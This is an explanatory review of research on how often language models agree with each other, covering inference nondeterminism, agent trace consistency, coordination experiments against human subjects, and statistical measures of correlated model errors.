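Learning from experience doesn't necessarily lead identical programs to different strategies. Suppose two programs are learning to play the divergence game with a coin. One chooses heads with probability p and the other with probability q. The first program's expected payoff is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which changes at a rate of 1 − 2q as p increases. If both start at 0.7, this rate is −0.4 for each, so both reduce their probability of heads by the same amount. Their probabilities stay equal after every update and settle at 0.5, where the programs succeed half the time.

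Now suppose one program starts at 0.51 and the other at 0.49. Their rates are +0.02 and −0.02, so they move apart. Eventually one always chooses heads and the other always chooses tails, so they succeed every time.

In *The Symmetry Trap*, another ICML 2026 paper, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In symmetric games that reward players for choosing different actions, learners with identical starting parameters remain identical and converge on the equilibrium in which both randomise in the same way. They call the resulting loss the Price of Monoculture. Differences between learners can grow, but they also derive a threshold below which differences in architecture are too small for the learners to escape this equilibrium. Their experiments with simple learners, language models and competing firms found significant losses, consistent with the theory.

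The trap depends on both learners making identical updates. Programs that learn separately, each from its own random experience, would make slightly different updates, and their behavior could diverge. Copies of a trained language model have the same parameters, so only different inputs or random draws can make them act differently.

### Why language models vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a language model always picks the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, so Corollary 1 ought to apply. In practice, the same prompt can still produce different answers.

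The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, if a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it first adds the two 4s to make 8, the total is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how such tiny differences can change a model's choice when the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied.

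Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, showed that repeating one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same graphics chip gave exactly the same result each time. The order of addition therefore doesn't change mainly because the chip runs many calculations in parallel and these finish in an unpredictable order, which was a common explanation.

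Identical requests can produce different outputs mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. To run efficiently, the software adds numbers in different orders for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The server is deterministic given all the requests it is processing, but each user controls only one of them, so the others act as hidden input.

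Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The agreement rate for these answers depends heavily on what counts as an action. It is about 98% if the action is the wording of the birthplace. If the action is the complete text, the rate is below 8%, because it cannot exceed the share of the most common answer.

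When Thinking Machines changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all thousand answers were identical. The change slowed the system. In a separate test with a smaller model, a thousand requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation.

Other studies found that the effect depends on how precisely the computer stores numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared answers to maths problems across different batch sizes and hardware. Over 90% of the answers differed somewhere with a common 16-bit format, but only 2.2% did with a 32-bit format. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) compared two 16-bit formats on the same hardware and found differences on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and test. Two companies that run the same model in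 different formats therefore use slightly different algorithms.

Du and Khan could reduce the problem by recalculating the final scores more precisely whenever the top two were close. On one type of chip, this increased the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points, but the benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more.

Changing the batch size does not always change the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt, run alone and in four different batches. The answer changed only in the batch of eight identical prompts, starting at token 58.

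Short decisions are much more stable than long texts. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, ran 32 financial cases ten times each at temperature zero. A small model on a local computer gave its usual verdict in all 320 runs, while a Claude Haiku model on its provider's servers did so in 319. Claude Opus 5 does not accept a temperature of zero, but it still gave its usual verdict in 959 of 960 runs with default settings. In the remaining run, it referred a credit application that it normally approved.

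Han cautions that single deviations like these cannot establish a reliable rate. They do show that perfect agreement isn't guaranteed, but they also suggest that rounding errors would be little help to users who need to differ. A rounding error can reverse a near tie, but if a model gives "Paris" a much higher probability than any other answer, it will still answer "Paris".

Updates can have a larger effect. Han ran the same cases on four releases of Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The second release gave the same usual verdict as the first on all 32 cases, but the third and fourth each matched the first on 29. Two banks that use different releases from the same provider are not using the same algorithm, even with identical policies and prompts.

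### Agreement over many steps

An agent makes a series of choices before it reaches a decision, and the result of each becomes part of the input to the next. Once two runs differ, their later inputs differ too, so one early difference can lead to many others.

The probability that two runs match at every step is the product of the agreement rates for each step, where each rate is the probability of a match given that all earlier steps matched. With ten steps at 0.95 each, the agreement rate for the whole trace (the record of steps) is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

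The same applies to ordinary text, which is generated one token at a time. If two answers match at each token with probability 0.998, they match for a thousand tokens only about 14% of the time.

Runs that take different steps can still reach the same decision. Suppose that runs with identical traces always end in the same decision, and that runs with different traces do so 80% of the time. The agreement rate for decisions is then:

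0.60 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.92

Han tested a very similar case, a system of ten cooperating agents all running Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. Pairs of runs had identical traces 45% of the time. Of the pairs with different traces, 84% still reached the same verdict, so verdicts agreed 91% of the time overall. A single agent running the same model had identical traces 97% of the time and always repeated its verdict.

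At the default temperature, no two traces from this model matched. Verdicts agreed between 53% and 79% of the time, depending on the number of agents. The lower figure is unimpressive because choosing at random among the two or three verdicts permitted in each case would give 33% to 50% agreement.

High agreement on decisions can also mean that a system has become less sensitive to its input. With a smaller Llama model, verdicts agreed 59% of the time with five agents and 79% with forty, but the forty-agent system also gave the same verdict to more of the cases. The system had initially cleared some of eight possible money-laundering cases and escalated the rest. With forty agents, it escalated all eight. Two banks using this system would agree more often about the same customer, but they would also treat different customers more alike.

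The first calculation assumed that identical traces lead to identical decisions, which holds only if the traces are complete. Khatchadourian found that an agent can repeat the same sequence of tools and still change its decision. The records listed the names of the tools but did not reliably include their inputs or outputs.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the consistency of agents in 1,140 runs of six models at a temperature of 1. The tools always gave the same response to the same request, so any differences came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partial matches, the sequences of tools had an average similarity of 0.87. The inputs to the tools, such as search terms and dates, had a similarity of 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final answers matched word for word.

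Agents that chose tools consistently completed 90% of their tasks correctly, compared with 61% for less consistent agents. Consistency in details such as wording was not significantly related to success, perhaps because many of the differences were trivial ("Alice" versus "alice", for example).

About 60% of the first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests that checking these steps would catch most of the variation. However, the tasks averaged only two or three tool calls, so most steps were early ones. In the example with ten steps at 0.95, only about a quarter of the first differences would occur in the first two steps.

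*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani and Chong, 2026) instead estimates how much two runs from the same point are likely to contradict each other over all their remaining steps. The estimate is available at every turn, so a developer doesn't have to wait for the run to finish. Using it improved the agents' progress on their tasks in all eight combinations of model and test.

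For people affected by agents, the final action often matters more than the steps before it. If two trading agents research a company differently but both sell its shares, they still push the price down together.

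## Do language models agree more than people do?

On simple open questions, language models agree with each other much more often than people do, even when the models come from different companies. They also do better than people when matching answers is rewarded, but worse when giving different answers is rewarded. The strongest evidence comes from the main experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, who asked 301 people and 16 language models twelve questions like "name any city in the world."

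### How the experiment worked

The other eleven questions asked for a professional athlete, a car manufacturer, a colour, a disease, a flower, a food, a geometric shape, a letter, a month, a positive number and a character trait. None of them listed options, because language models tend to favour whatever appears early in a list.

The experiment had three arms, or treatment groups, one for each version of a question. In the picking arm, subjects only had to give a valid answer. In the coordination arm, they earned a reward for matching the answer of another randomly chosen subject, and in the divergence arm, for giving a different one. People were paired with people and models with models.

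Agreement in the picking arm measures primary monoculture, and any rise or fall from that level in the other two arms measures strategic monoculture. For example, two people in the picking arm may both name blue because they like it. If more people name blue when a match earns money, some must be thinking about what others will say.

The researchers recruited the human participants, all US residents, on 24 November 2025 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each arm had between 97 and 105 people, and each person answered all twelve questions. They received $1 for taking part and could win another $1. In the coordination and divergence arms, this bonus depended on one randomly selected question. Participants had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting. To discourage people from asking a chatbot, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and recorded how often each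 person switched browser tabs.

The models came from seven developers and ranged from small open models to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered each question 50 times in each arm, for a total of 28,800 responses (3 × 16 × 50 × 12). The models received no payment, but their prompts mentioned a reward.

### Agreement in the three arms

The table shows agreement rates averaged over the twelve questions.

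| | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, averaged over all pairs | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Both people and models changed their answers in the direction the incentives rewarded. Two copies of a model would win the coordination game 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. In the divergence game, two people would win 96% of the time, compared with 73% for two copies of a model.

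In every arm, all 16 models agreed with themselves more than people agreed with each other. DeepSeek-8B came closest to people in the picking arm, with a self-agreement rate of 28%, and DeepSeek-R1 came closest in the divergence arm, with 11%.

Some models' self-agreement rates barely changed with the task, or changed in the wrong direction. Gemma3-27B agreed with itself 92% of the time when picking, 92% when coordinating and 93% in the divergence arm, where the goal was to differ. Excluding it would lower the average self-agreement rate in that arm from 27% to about 23%.

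Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with itself less often when asked to coordinate (79%) than when simply asked to pick (89%). Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 also fell, by about five points each. Sonnet's agreement may have fallen because it wrote no reasoning when asked to pick but about seven sentences per answer when asked to coordinate. As with agents that work in many steps, longer reasoning gives two runs more chances to diverge.

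### Focal points

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal points" for answers that stand out, such as the Eiffel Tower as a meeting place in Paris. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who must name the same number between 1 and 100. Players who choose at random match 1% of the time, but people do much better because they tend to say 1, 50 or 100.

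An answer can stand out in several ways. Mehta and colleagues used the term primary salience for the tendency to give the answer that comes to mind when there is no incentive. With secondary salience, a player chooses the answer they think will probably come to the other player's mind. With Schelling salience, a player looks for an answer that some rule singles out, such as the lowest number, even if few people would think of it first.

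On the number question, the models' most common answers in the picking arm were 7 (37%) and 42 (33%), while 1 made up only 5.8% of answers. In the coordination arm, 1 made up 78.8%. If the models had only been predicting each other's spontaneous choices, they should have said 7 or 42. The number 1 is a better focal point because it is the first positive whole number.

Something similar happened with letters. The share of the models' answers that were "e", the most common letter in English text, rose from 8% to 50%, but another 46% were "a", the first letter of the alphabet. Both letters stand out, so the models often failed to match.

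People moved towards focal points too, but less sharply. The most popular number was 2 in both arms, and its share rose from 20% to 33%. Among months, November's share rose from 11% to 36%, probably because the experiment took place in November. The models' most common month was January, at 51%.

In the coordination arm, people and models had the same most common answer on only four of the twelve questions: blue, rose, pizza and honesty. People preferred Ford, New York and Michael Jordan, while the models preferred Toyota, Paris and LeBron James. Such differences would matter if a person had to coordinate with a model. In the coordination arm, 47% of people named Ford and 23% named Toyota, compared with 2% and 98% of the models' answers. The agreement rate between a person and a model is therefore about:

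0.47 × 0.02 + 0.23 × 0.98 ≈ 0.23

Two people would name the same manufacturer about 30% of the time, and two models about 96% of the time. A model that coordinates very well with other models can still coordinate worse with a person than another person would.

When the models had to differ, they often switched from the obvious answers to the same less obvious ones. In the divergence arm, September made up 30% of their months, the pentagon 20% of their shapes, and kuru, a very rare brain disease, 5% of their diseases. LeBron James was still their most common athlete, but his share was 13%, down from 68% in the picking arm.

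### What the models wrote before answering

Many of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and they wrote more when the task was harder. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 11 sentences per answer in the picking arm, 68 in the coordination arm and 179 in the divergence arm. People also took longest in the divergence arm, at 4.9 minutes for the whole survey, compared with less than four in the other arms.

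Ballestero and colleagues collected 227,907 sentences from this text that contained words such as "salient", "obscure" and "randomize", or their synonyms, and used a measure of similarity in meaning to check whether each sentence favoured or rejected the idea. Most sentences in the picking and coordination arms favoured salient answers, while most in the divergence arm were about obscure ones.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each complete piece of reasoning and identified its main strategy, without being told which arm the text came from. In the coordination arm, it mostly found secondary and Schelling salience. Such strategic reasoning was 68 percentage points more common there than in the picking arm, but the agreement rate was only 14 points higher. In the divergence arm, the share of texts about choosing obscure answers also rose by 68 points, while agreement fell by 31 points.

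The researchers conclude that models often state the correct strategy even in the divergence arm, where they perform poorly. But the comparison between 68 and 14 points exaggerates the problem, because a model that already agrees with itself 89% of the time cannot gain 68 points.

In the divergence arm, the strategy the models stated was also only partly correct. An obscure answer helps if the other player chooses something else, but two copies of a model that search for an obscure answer in the same way may find the same one. Choosing at random from a long list avoids this problem, but the models discussed random choice less often than obscurity.

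Longer reasoning did not always come with more varied answers. In the divergence arm, Phi-4's reasoning version wrote almost twice as much as DeepSeek-R1, but its self-agreement rate was 24%, compared with 11% for DeepSeek-R1. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of what caused an answer.

### Telling a model who the other player is

The standard prompts told each model that the other player was another language model. In a further test, the prompts described the other player as an identical copy. Self-agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in the coordination arm and fell by 2.0 in the divergence arm. Both changes were small but statistically significant improvements.

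When the prompts instead described the other player as "another person", self-agreement rose by 1.2 points in the divergence arm, which was slightly worse, and did not change significantly in the coordination arm.

When models expected to face a copy of themselves, their reasoning changed much more than their answers. They wrote more about choosing at random when they had to differ. When they had to match, they relied more on Schelling salience and less on guessing what the other player would think of.

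The small effect in the divergence arm makes sense because both copies receive the same new information, so there is still no difference between them.

### Is the comparison fair?

Comparing copies of one model with a group of different people is a bit like comparing one person's answers with a crowd's. A person asked to name a city fifty times, with their memory erased each time, might also give the same answer very often. The agreement rates for pairs of different models are therefore fairer to compare with the rates for people.

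On that comparison, models still agree more than people in all three arms, but the gaps are smaller. In the picking arm, models agree 36% of the time instead of 58%, compared with 14% for people. Some reduction was inevitable, because copies must on average agree at least as often as different algorithms. In the divergence arm, two different models succeed 92% of the time, close to the 96% for people.

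Agreement between different models fell by 78% from the picking arm to the divergence arm (from 36% to 8%), a larger proportional drop than the 71% among people (from 14% to 4%). The models still agreed more than people in the divergence arm, mostly because their answers were more similar to begin with.

The rate for copies is still the right one for predicting how often two people who use the same assistant will agree. Going by the averages in the picking arm, if two people accepted whatever a model suggested instead of choosing for themselves, their agreement rate would rise from 14% to 58% if they used the same model, and to 36% if they used different ones.

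The 16 models, however, are less independent of each other than 16 people. Four were DeepSeek models, and three of these were built on Llama or Qwen models, which were also in the experiment. A set with one model per developer might have agreed somewhat less. The human sample was narrow too, because the researchers wanted people with a shared culture. People from many countries would probably have agreed less often than this American group, which would have widened the gap between models and people.

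The prompts also differed between arms. The researchers told the models to "think thoroughly" in the coordination and divergence arms, but not in the picking arm. When they repeated the picking arm with this instruction for the 14 models still available, self-agreement fell from 57% to 45%, and agreement across all pairs fell from 35% to 26%. Even on the comparison least favourable to the claim, models agreed nearly twice as often as people.

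This change affects the estimates of strategic monoculture more. For the same 14 models, self-agreement was about 73% in the coordination arm and 26% in the divergence arm. Compared with the new picking rate of 45%, the incentive to match raised agreement by about 28 points instead of 16, and the incentive to differ lowered it by 19 points instead of 31. So some of the variety in the divergence arm came from longer thinking, which would have made answers more varied even without an incentive to differ.

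### Where people coordinate better

The models' advantage at matching depends on the questions. Aharon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from an earlier study of around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions for each city. Each person in that study was told either to pick an answer, to guess what a random partner would pick, or to try to choose the same answer as a partner.

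Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models, and their main results cover seven open models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different random orders. They multiplied the agreement rate by the number of options, so that random choice would score 1 however many options a question had.

Models agreed more than people when they only had to pick an answer, as in the experiment with open questions. Their lead narrowed when they had to guess or coordinate. They remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones.

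The people seem to have relied on cultural or personal associations that made one option stand out. The models relied more on features such as an option's position in the list. This works poorly when the order is random, because two players who both pick the first option may choose different answers.

Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then picked the first option in the shuffled list. Asking models to choose the option most salient to humans also had little effect, but asking for the one most culturally relevant to humans brought them up to or above the human level in both cities. The relevant knowledge was evidently in the models, but they did not use it without a hint.

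In an informal test, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, five reasoning models from different companies tried to match each other's answers on 75 short prompts. A model earned one point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer, for a maximum of four per prompt. GPT-5 did best with an average of 1.84, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 1.64. Adding up the scores gives 322 matching pairs of answers out of 750, an agreement rate of about 43%.

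All five models chose 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and all five answered "pond" when asked for a minor lake. Four of the five answered "Springfield" when asked for a minor town in the USA. But Grok 4 answered "Grok" when asked for an AI model. It also answered "llama" when asked for an animal, while the others answered "dog" or "cat". The prompt "A rich man" produced five different answers, including "A poor man" and "nothing".

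One commenter argued that the matches reflected shared habits, not reasoning about the other players. The test's author replied with an extract from Claude's reasoning in which it explicitly looked for a "schelling point answer". This shows that the model understood the game, but not how much that helped. Measuring the effect would have required a version with no reward for matching, like the picking arm. The test also had no human participants, so it cannot show whether 43% is better than people would do.

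### Newer models and arbitrary conventions

The models in the main experiment date from 2025 or earlier. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and, in some experiments, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that even strong models often fail to coordinate when no answer clearly stands out.

In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by turning a light on or leaving it off, which uses no points. She can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which guarantees a total of 5. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

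The light helps only if both players use the same code. Suppose that Bob always guesses, and interprets the light as Alice intended with probability p. The expected score is then:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. Since "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, two players who have never met should normally pay to remove the wall.

Many models used the light instead. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned it on for a cat, so it coordinated well with itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better, but it chose one anyway. GPT-5.2, playing as Bob, called the opposite code the "natural convention" and guessed wrong. Pairs of different models generally scored well below the guaranteed 5 points.

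Models failed in similar ways when they wrote programs to play the game. A common rule was to put the animals and the light settings in order and then match them up. Many programs put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so "cat" went with "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which paired "cat" with "off". Both orders seem natural, but they give opposite codes. Putting the animals in alphabetical order would also fail if one program used English and the other German, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

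In another game, players chose from a set of levers. One lever paid slightly more than the rest, and another had a big red arrow. Either could serve as a focal point if both players chose it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

Telling models that they faced an identical copy worsened their results. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information, but only about 5% of the time with it. In the remaining cases with the information, it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, the same information slightly improved the results. This may be because models naming a city only need to pick a popular answer, while models using a light also need to agree on what it means.

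Larger or newer models were not consistently better. The small models Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B usually found the safe solution, while the much larger Qwen3-Max did not. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall more often when it reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

These results are consistent with the high agreement on cities and colours. Models agree when their training has made one answer much more prominent than the others. When two answers are equally natural, different models may consistently choose different ones. Hayler and colleagues improved performance in the cat and dog game by adding a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. The models then consistently removed the wall.

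### Longer and more creative answers

Exact matching is too strict for longer answers because two people can express the same idea in different words. Researchers often use an embedding model instead, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculate the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 if the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. Unlike the agreement rate, this measure counts similar answers as partial agreement.

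Wenger and Kenett (2025) used this method in *We're Different, We're the Same* to compare language models with 102 people on three creativity tests. In the first, the models and people listed unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a fork or a hammer. In the second, they gave a chain of up to 20 words, each the first that came to mind after the previous one. In the third, they gave ten words as unrelated to each other as possible.

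The models' answers scored as well as people's or better individually, but they were much more similar to each other than people's answers were. This remained true when the researchers included only one model from each of seven developers, so the similarity was not only due to comparing closely related models. Instructions to be more creative made the models' answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than people's.

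The tests make this good evidence that the models shared ideas, not only a writing style. Two essays might seem alike because they share stock phrases or a layout, but that is less likely with two lists of uses for a fork.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied a broader range of requests, taken from real conversations with chatbots. They had 25 models answer each request 50 times, then found the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers. On average, these came from about eight different models, though all 50 should have come from a single model if each had its own distinctive way of answering.

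Their best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". They reported that the answers fell into two main groups, which described time as a river or as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, rechecked this with answers from 43 of the original study's models. About 90% of the answers used a river and 3% used weaving. The rest used a variety of rarer images, such as a thief.

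The two groups were really one very large group and many small ones, but the answers were still not varied. If 90% of answers mention a river, two answers chosen at random will both mention one about 81% of the time (0.9²).

However, time was an unusually favourable example for showing agreement. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models on twelve topics, the metaphors for time were among the least varied. Neither study had a usable human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some answers from people online, but left them out because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them. A group of people might also choose the river metaphor very often, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

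Schaeffer and colleagues also found that cosine similarity can make different ideas look alike. Jiang and colleagues had treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and in one of their tests 61% of pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded it. But 20% to 32% of the pairs that Schaeffer and colleagues had classified as expressing different ideas also exceeded it. Answers to one prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary, which raises their similarity even when one is about a river and the other about a thief. The models' answers were still more alike than this effect would explain, but the excess was smaller than the original comparison suggested.

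Newer models appear to be growing more alike on such tasks. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared only models that different providers released at around the same time, and measured the distance between their answers as 1 minus the cosine similarity.

On the test of unusual uses for objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest. On 100 of the chatbot requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that the trend did not depend on a few models, the researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different models representing each provider. The distance fell every time on both sets of prompts.

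Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study measures similarity between models but not how much any one model's answers vary. It also does not identify why the models' answers are similar. Providers may have used more of the same training data or similar training methods, or trained their models on each other's outputs. Still, the study gives no sign that the similarity seen in the 2025 experiments has disappeared in newer models.

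There is less evidence about how models compare with people in professional decisions. *Bias in AI and HR Recruiting Decisions*, a 2026 study by Houser, Wang and Rao cited by Ballestero and colleagues, found that language models agreed with each other more than human resources professionals did when evaluating CVs. Evaluating CVs is closer than naming a colour to a decision that affects someone's life, but the agreement is harder to interpret, because evaluators may also agree when they correctly recognise the better applicants.

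## How much agreement is too much?

Two models that are both good at a task will often agree because both are right, so a high agreement rate alone cannot show monoculture. We have to compare it with a null model, a statistical description of how much agreement to expect if the models were independent. Researchers who used different null models have reached opposite conclusions from almost the same data.

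### Agreement between accurate models

Suppose one model answers a proportion p₁ of questions correctly and another answers a proportion p₂. If their successes are independent, both are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Adding these gives the simplest null model:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If their errors are independent, two models that are each 80% accurate should agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 of the questions. The figure is about 0.91 at 95% accuracy and only 0.5 at 50%. Two models count as agreeing here when both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

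The formula treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose instead that both models always succeed on half of the questions and succeed 60% of the time on the other half. Each is still 80% accurate overall. They always agree on the easy half, and on the hard half they agree with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Overall agreement is therefore:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.76

The models are independent on each question, but they agree eight percentage points more often than the formula predicts, only because the same questions are hard for both. In general, the gap is twice the covariance between the two models' chances of success across questions, so it grows as the questions vary more in difficulty.

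Difficulty has a larger proportional effect on joint failures. In this example both models fail on 8% of questions, twice the 4% that the simple formula predicts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity for such failures. If the error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation between errors is ρ, then:

both wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁)) × √(e₂(1 − e₂))

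With error rates of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.25, this gives 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.08, which matches the example. The identity holds whatever caused the correlation, so we can't use it to tell whether the cause was questions of unequal difficulty or shared training data.

Accuracy scores alone don't determine how often two models are wrong on the same question. Models with error rates of 10% and 5% will both be wrong on 0.5% of questions if their errors are independent, but on 5% if the better model errs only where the other does.

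### Agreement on wrong answers

An analyst can set aside agreement on correct answers by looking only at questions that two models both get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

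| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both models err | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs of models above the expected rate | 97.5% | 100% |

The expected rates differ because HELM questions have three wrong options and most of the Hugging Face questions have nine.

Some pairs of models answered almost identically. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both got about 22% of the HELM questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

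They also used a regression to find which features went with agreement on errors. On HELM, if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often, while coming from the same company added only about two points. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added about five points, less than a shared company (nearly seven) or a shared base architecture (nearly eight).

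More accurate models can fail together less often even when their errors are more highly correlated. By the identity above, two models with error rates of 5% and a correlation of 0.6 are both wrong on about 3% of questions, while two models with error rates of 30% and a correlation of 0.1 are both wrong on about 11%. The more accurate pair is therefore safer for someone who needs at least one right answer. But it is worse for someone who uses one model to check the other, because the second model is right on only 38% of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 63% for the less accurate pair.

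The random baseline is also weak because it assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive. They rarely are, and a well-written question usually includes a tempting one. Suppose two models err independently, but each picks the tempting option in three-quarters of its errors and each of the other two options in one-eighth. When both models are wrong, they will choose the same answer about 59% of the time, which is almost exactly the HELM result.

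*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how strong this attraction can be. On its benchmark, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These shared errors hurt the majority vote of 15 models, which scored 84%, even though the best single model scored 91% and at least one model was right on 98% of questions. It is unclear from these figures whether the wrong options would have attracted people just as much, or only systems trained on similar text.

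Mistakes in the answer key could make accurate models look especially alike. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 questions out of 100, and two strong models both give the true answer to those 5, so both are marked wrong. Both also get 5 other questions wrong, and on a third of these they give the same wrong answer. Their agreement rate on "errors" is then about 67%. For two weak models that get 40 other questions wrong instead of 5, with everything else the same, the rate would be only about 41%.

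Kim and colleagues' third dataset had a related problem. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For 450 of the pairs, the researchers calculated each model's error by subtracting their own rating from the model's. The correlation between errors was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. But any mistake in the human rating affects both models' calculated errors. If the human and model ratings were equally noisy and their noise was independent, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.5. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective.

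Numerical estimates are a useful check because difficulty alone should make errors larger without pushing them in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. The average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83, partly because of a few extreme quantities. Limiting the influence of these quantities and removing a general tendency linked to the size of the answer lowered the correlation to between 0.60 and 0.69. An audit identified 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those answers made little difference. Similar training text or the way the questions were written could explain the remaining correlation.

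### A score adjusted for chance

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted one score that used all the questions and corrected for accuracy. They started from error consistency, a measure that other researchers had developed to compare image classifiers with people:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

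The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the largest excess possible. In the example with easy and hard questions, the score is (0.76 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.25.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident a model was. Goel and colleagues' measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), changes both terms of the formula. Observed agreement becomes the agreement rate between the two models' answers, calculated from their probabilities for each question and then averaged. For the expected agreement, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If every question has n options, then:

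expected agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (n − 1)

Dividing by n − 1 assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that each average 0.8 on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their CAPA score is about 0.28. A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

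A low score, like a low agreement rate, does not prove that two models differ. Two identical models would score 0 if every question had two options and both models gave each option a 50% probability.

Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, as Kim and colleagues had found with a simpler measure. Goel's team also tested nine models as judges of other models' free-text answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

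CAPA corrects for each model's overall accuracy, but not for which questions are hard. If the models in the easy-and-hard example pick uniformly at random among three wrong options whenever they err, their CAPA score is about 0.15, even though their answers to each question are independent.

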